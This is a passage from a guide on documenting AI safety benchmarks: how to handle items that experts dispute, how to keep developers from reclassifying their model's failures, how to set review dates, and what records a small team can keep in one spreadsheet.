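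A company could also try to have its failures reclassified as contested. Model P failed 17 of the 170 agreed items. If its developer found an expert to dispute ten of them, and those ten were moved to the contested group, P's result on agreed items would rise from 153 of 170 (90%) to 153 of 160 (96%). To prevent this, the benchmark's maintainers can settle the list of contested items before testing any model. They can record later objections with the date and the name of whoever paid the expert, and reclassify items only in the next version, after a review by people with no stake in the result.

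Developers also have little reason to keep the records current, since updates cost money and bring them little credit. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and notices that tell users when to stop using an old release, but that benchmarks have no comparable system. Developers can set a review date at publication with little effort, and once it passes, users can see that the records may be out of date, even if nobody returns to the project. Buyers and conferences could create a stronger incentive by refusing scores from benchmarks whose review date has passed.

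### A minimum version for a small team

A team with two or three experts can keep the essential information in one spreadsheet and one page of text. The spreadsheet has a row for each item, with columns for each expert's rating on each dimension, the final label, how the team chose it, and the reason for any split. Nobody overwrites the original ratings. If two experts split on 30 of 200 items and each spends two minutes per split writing down a reason, this takes two hours of expert time.

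The page describes the experts in general terms and names whoever chose and paid them. It also covers their training, the reliability of each dimension, how many items were dropped and why, the rubric version, and the review date. The full rubric goes in the same folder.

A team this small can't test whether its experts represent different outlooks, so it shouldn't report results by framework. It can instead report the pass rate on agreed items and a range for the whole benchmark, counting every contested item first as a failure and then as a pass. The range would be 76.5% to 91.5% for Model P and 74% to 89% for Model Q. The large overlap shows that the benchmark does not establish which model is safer.
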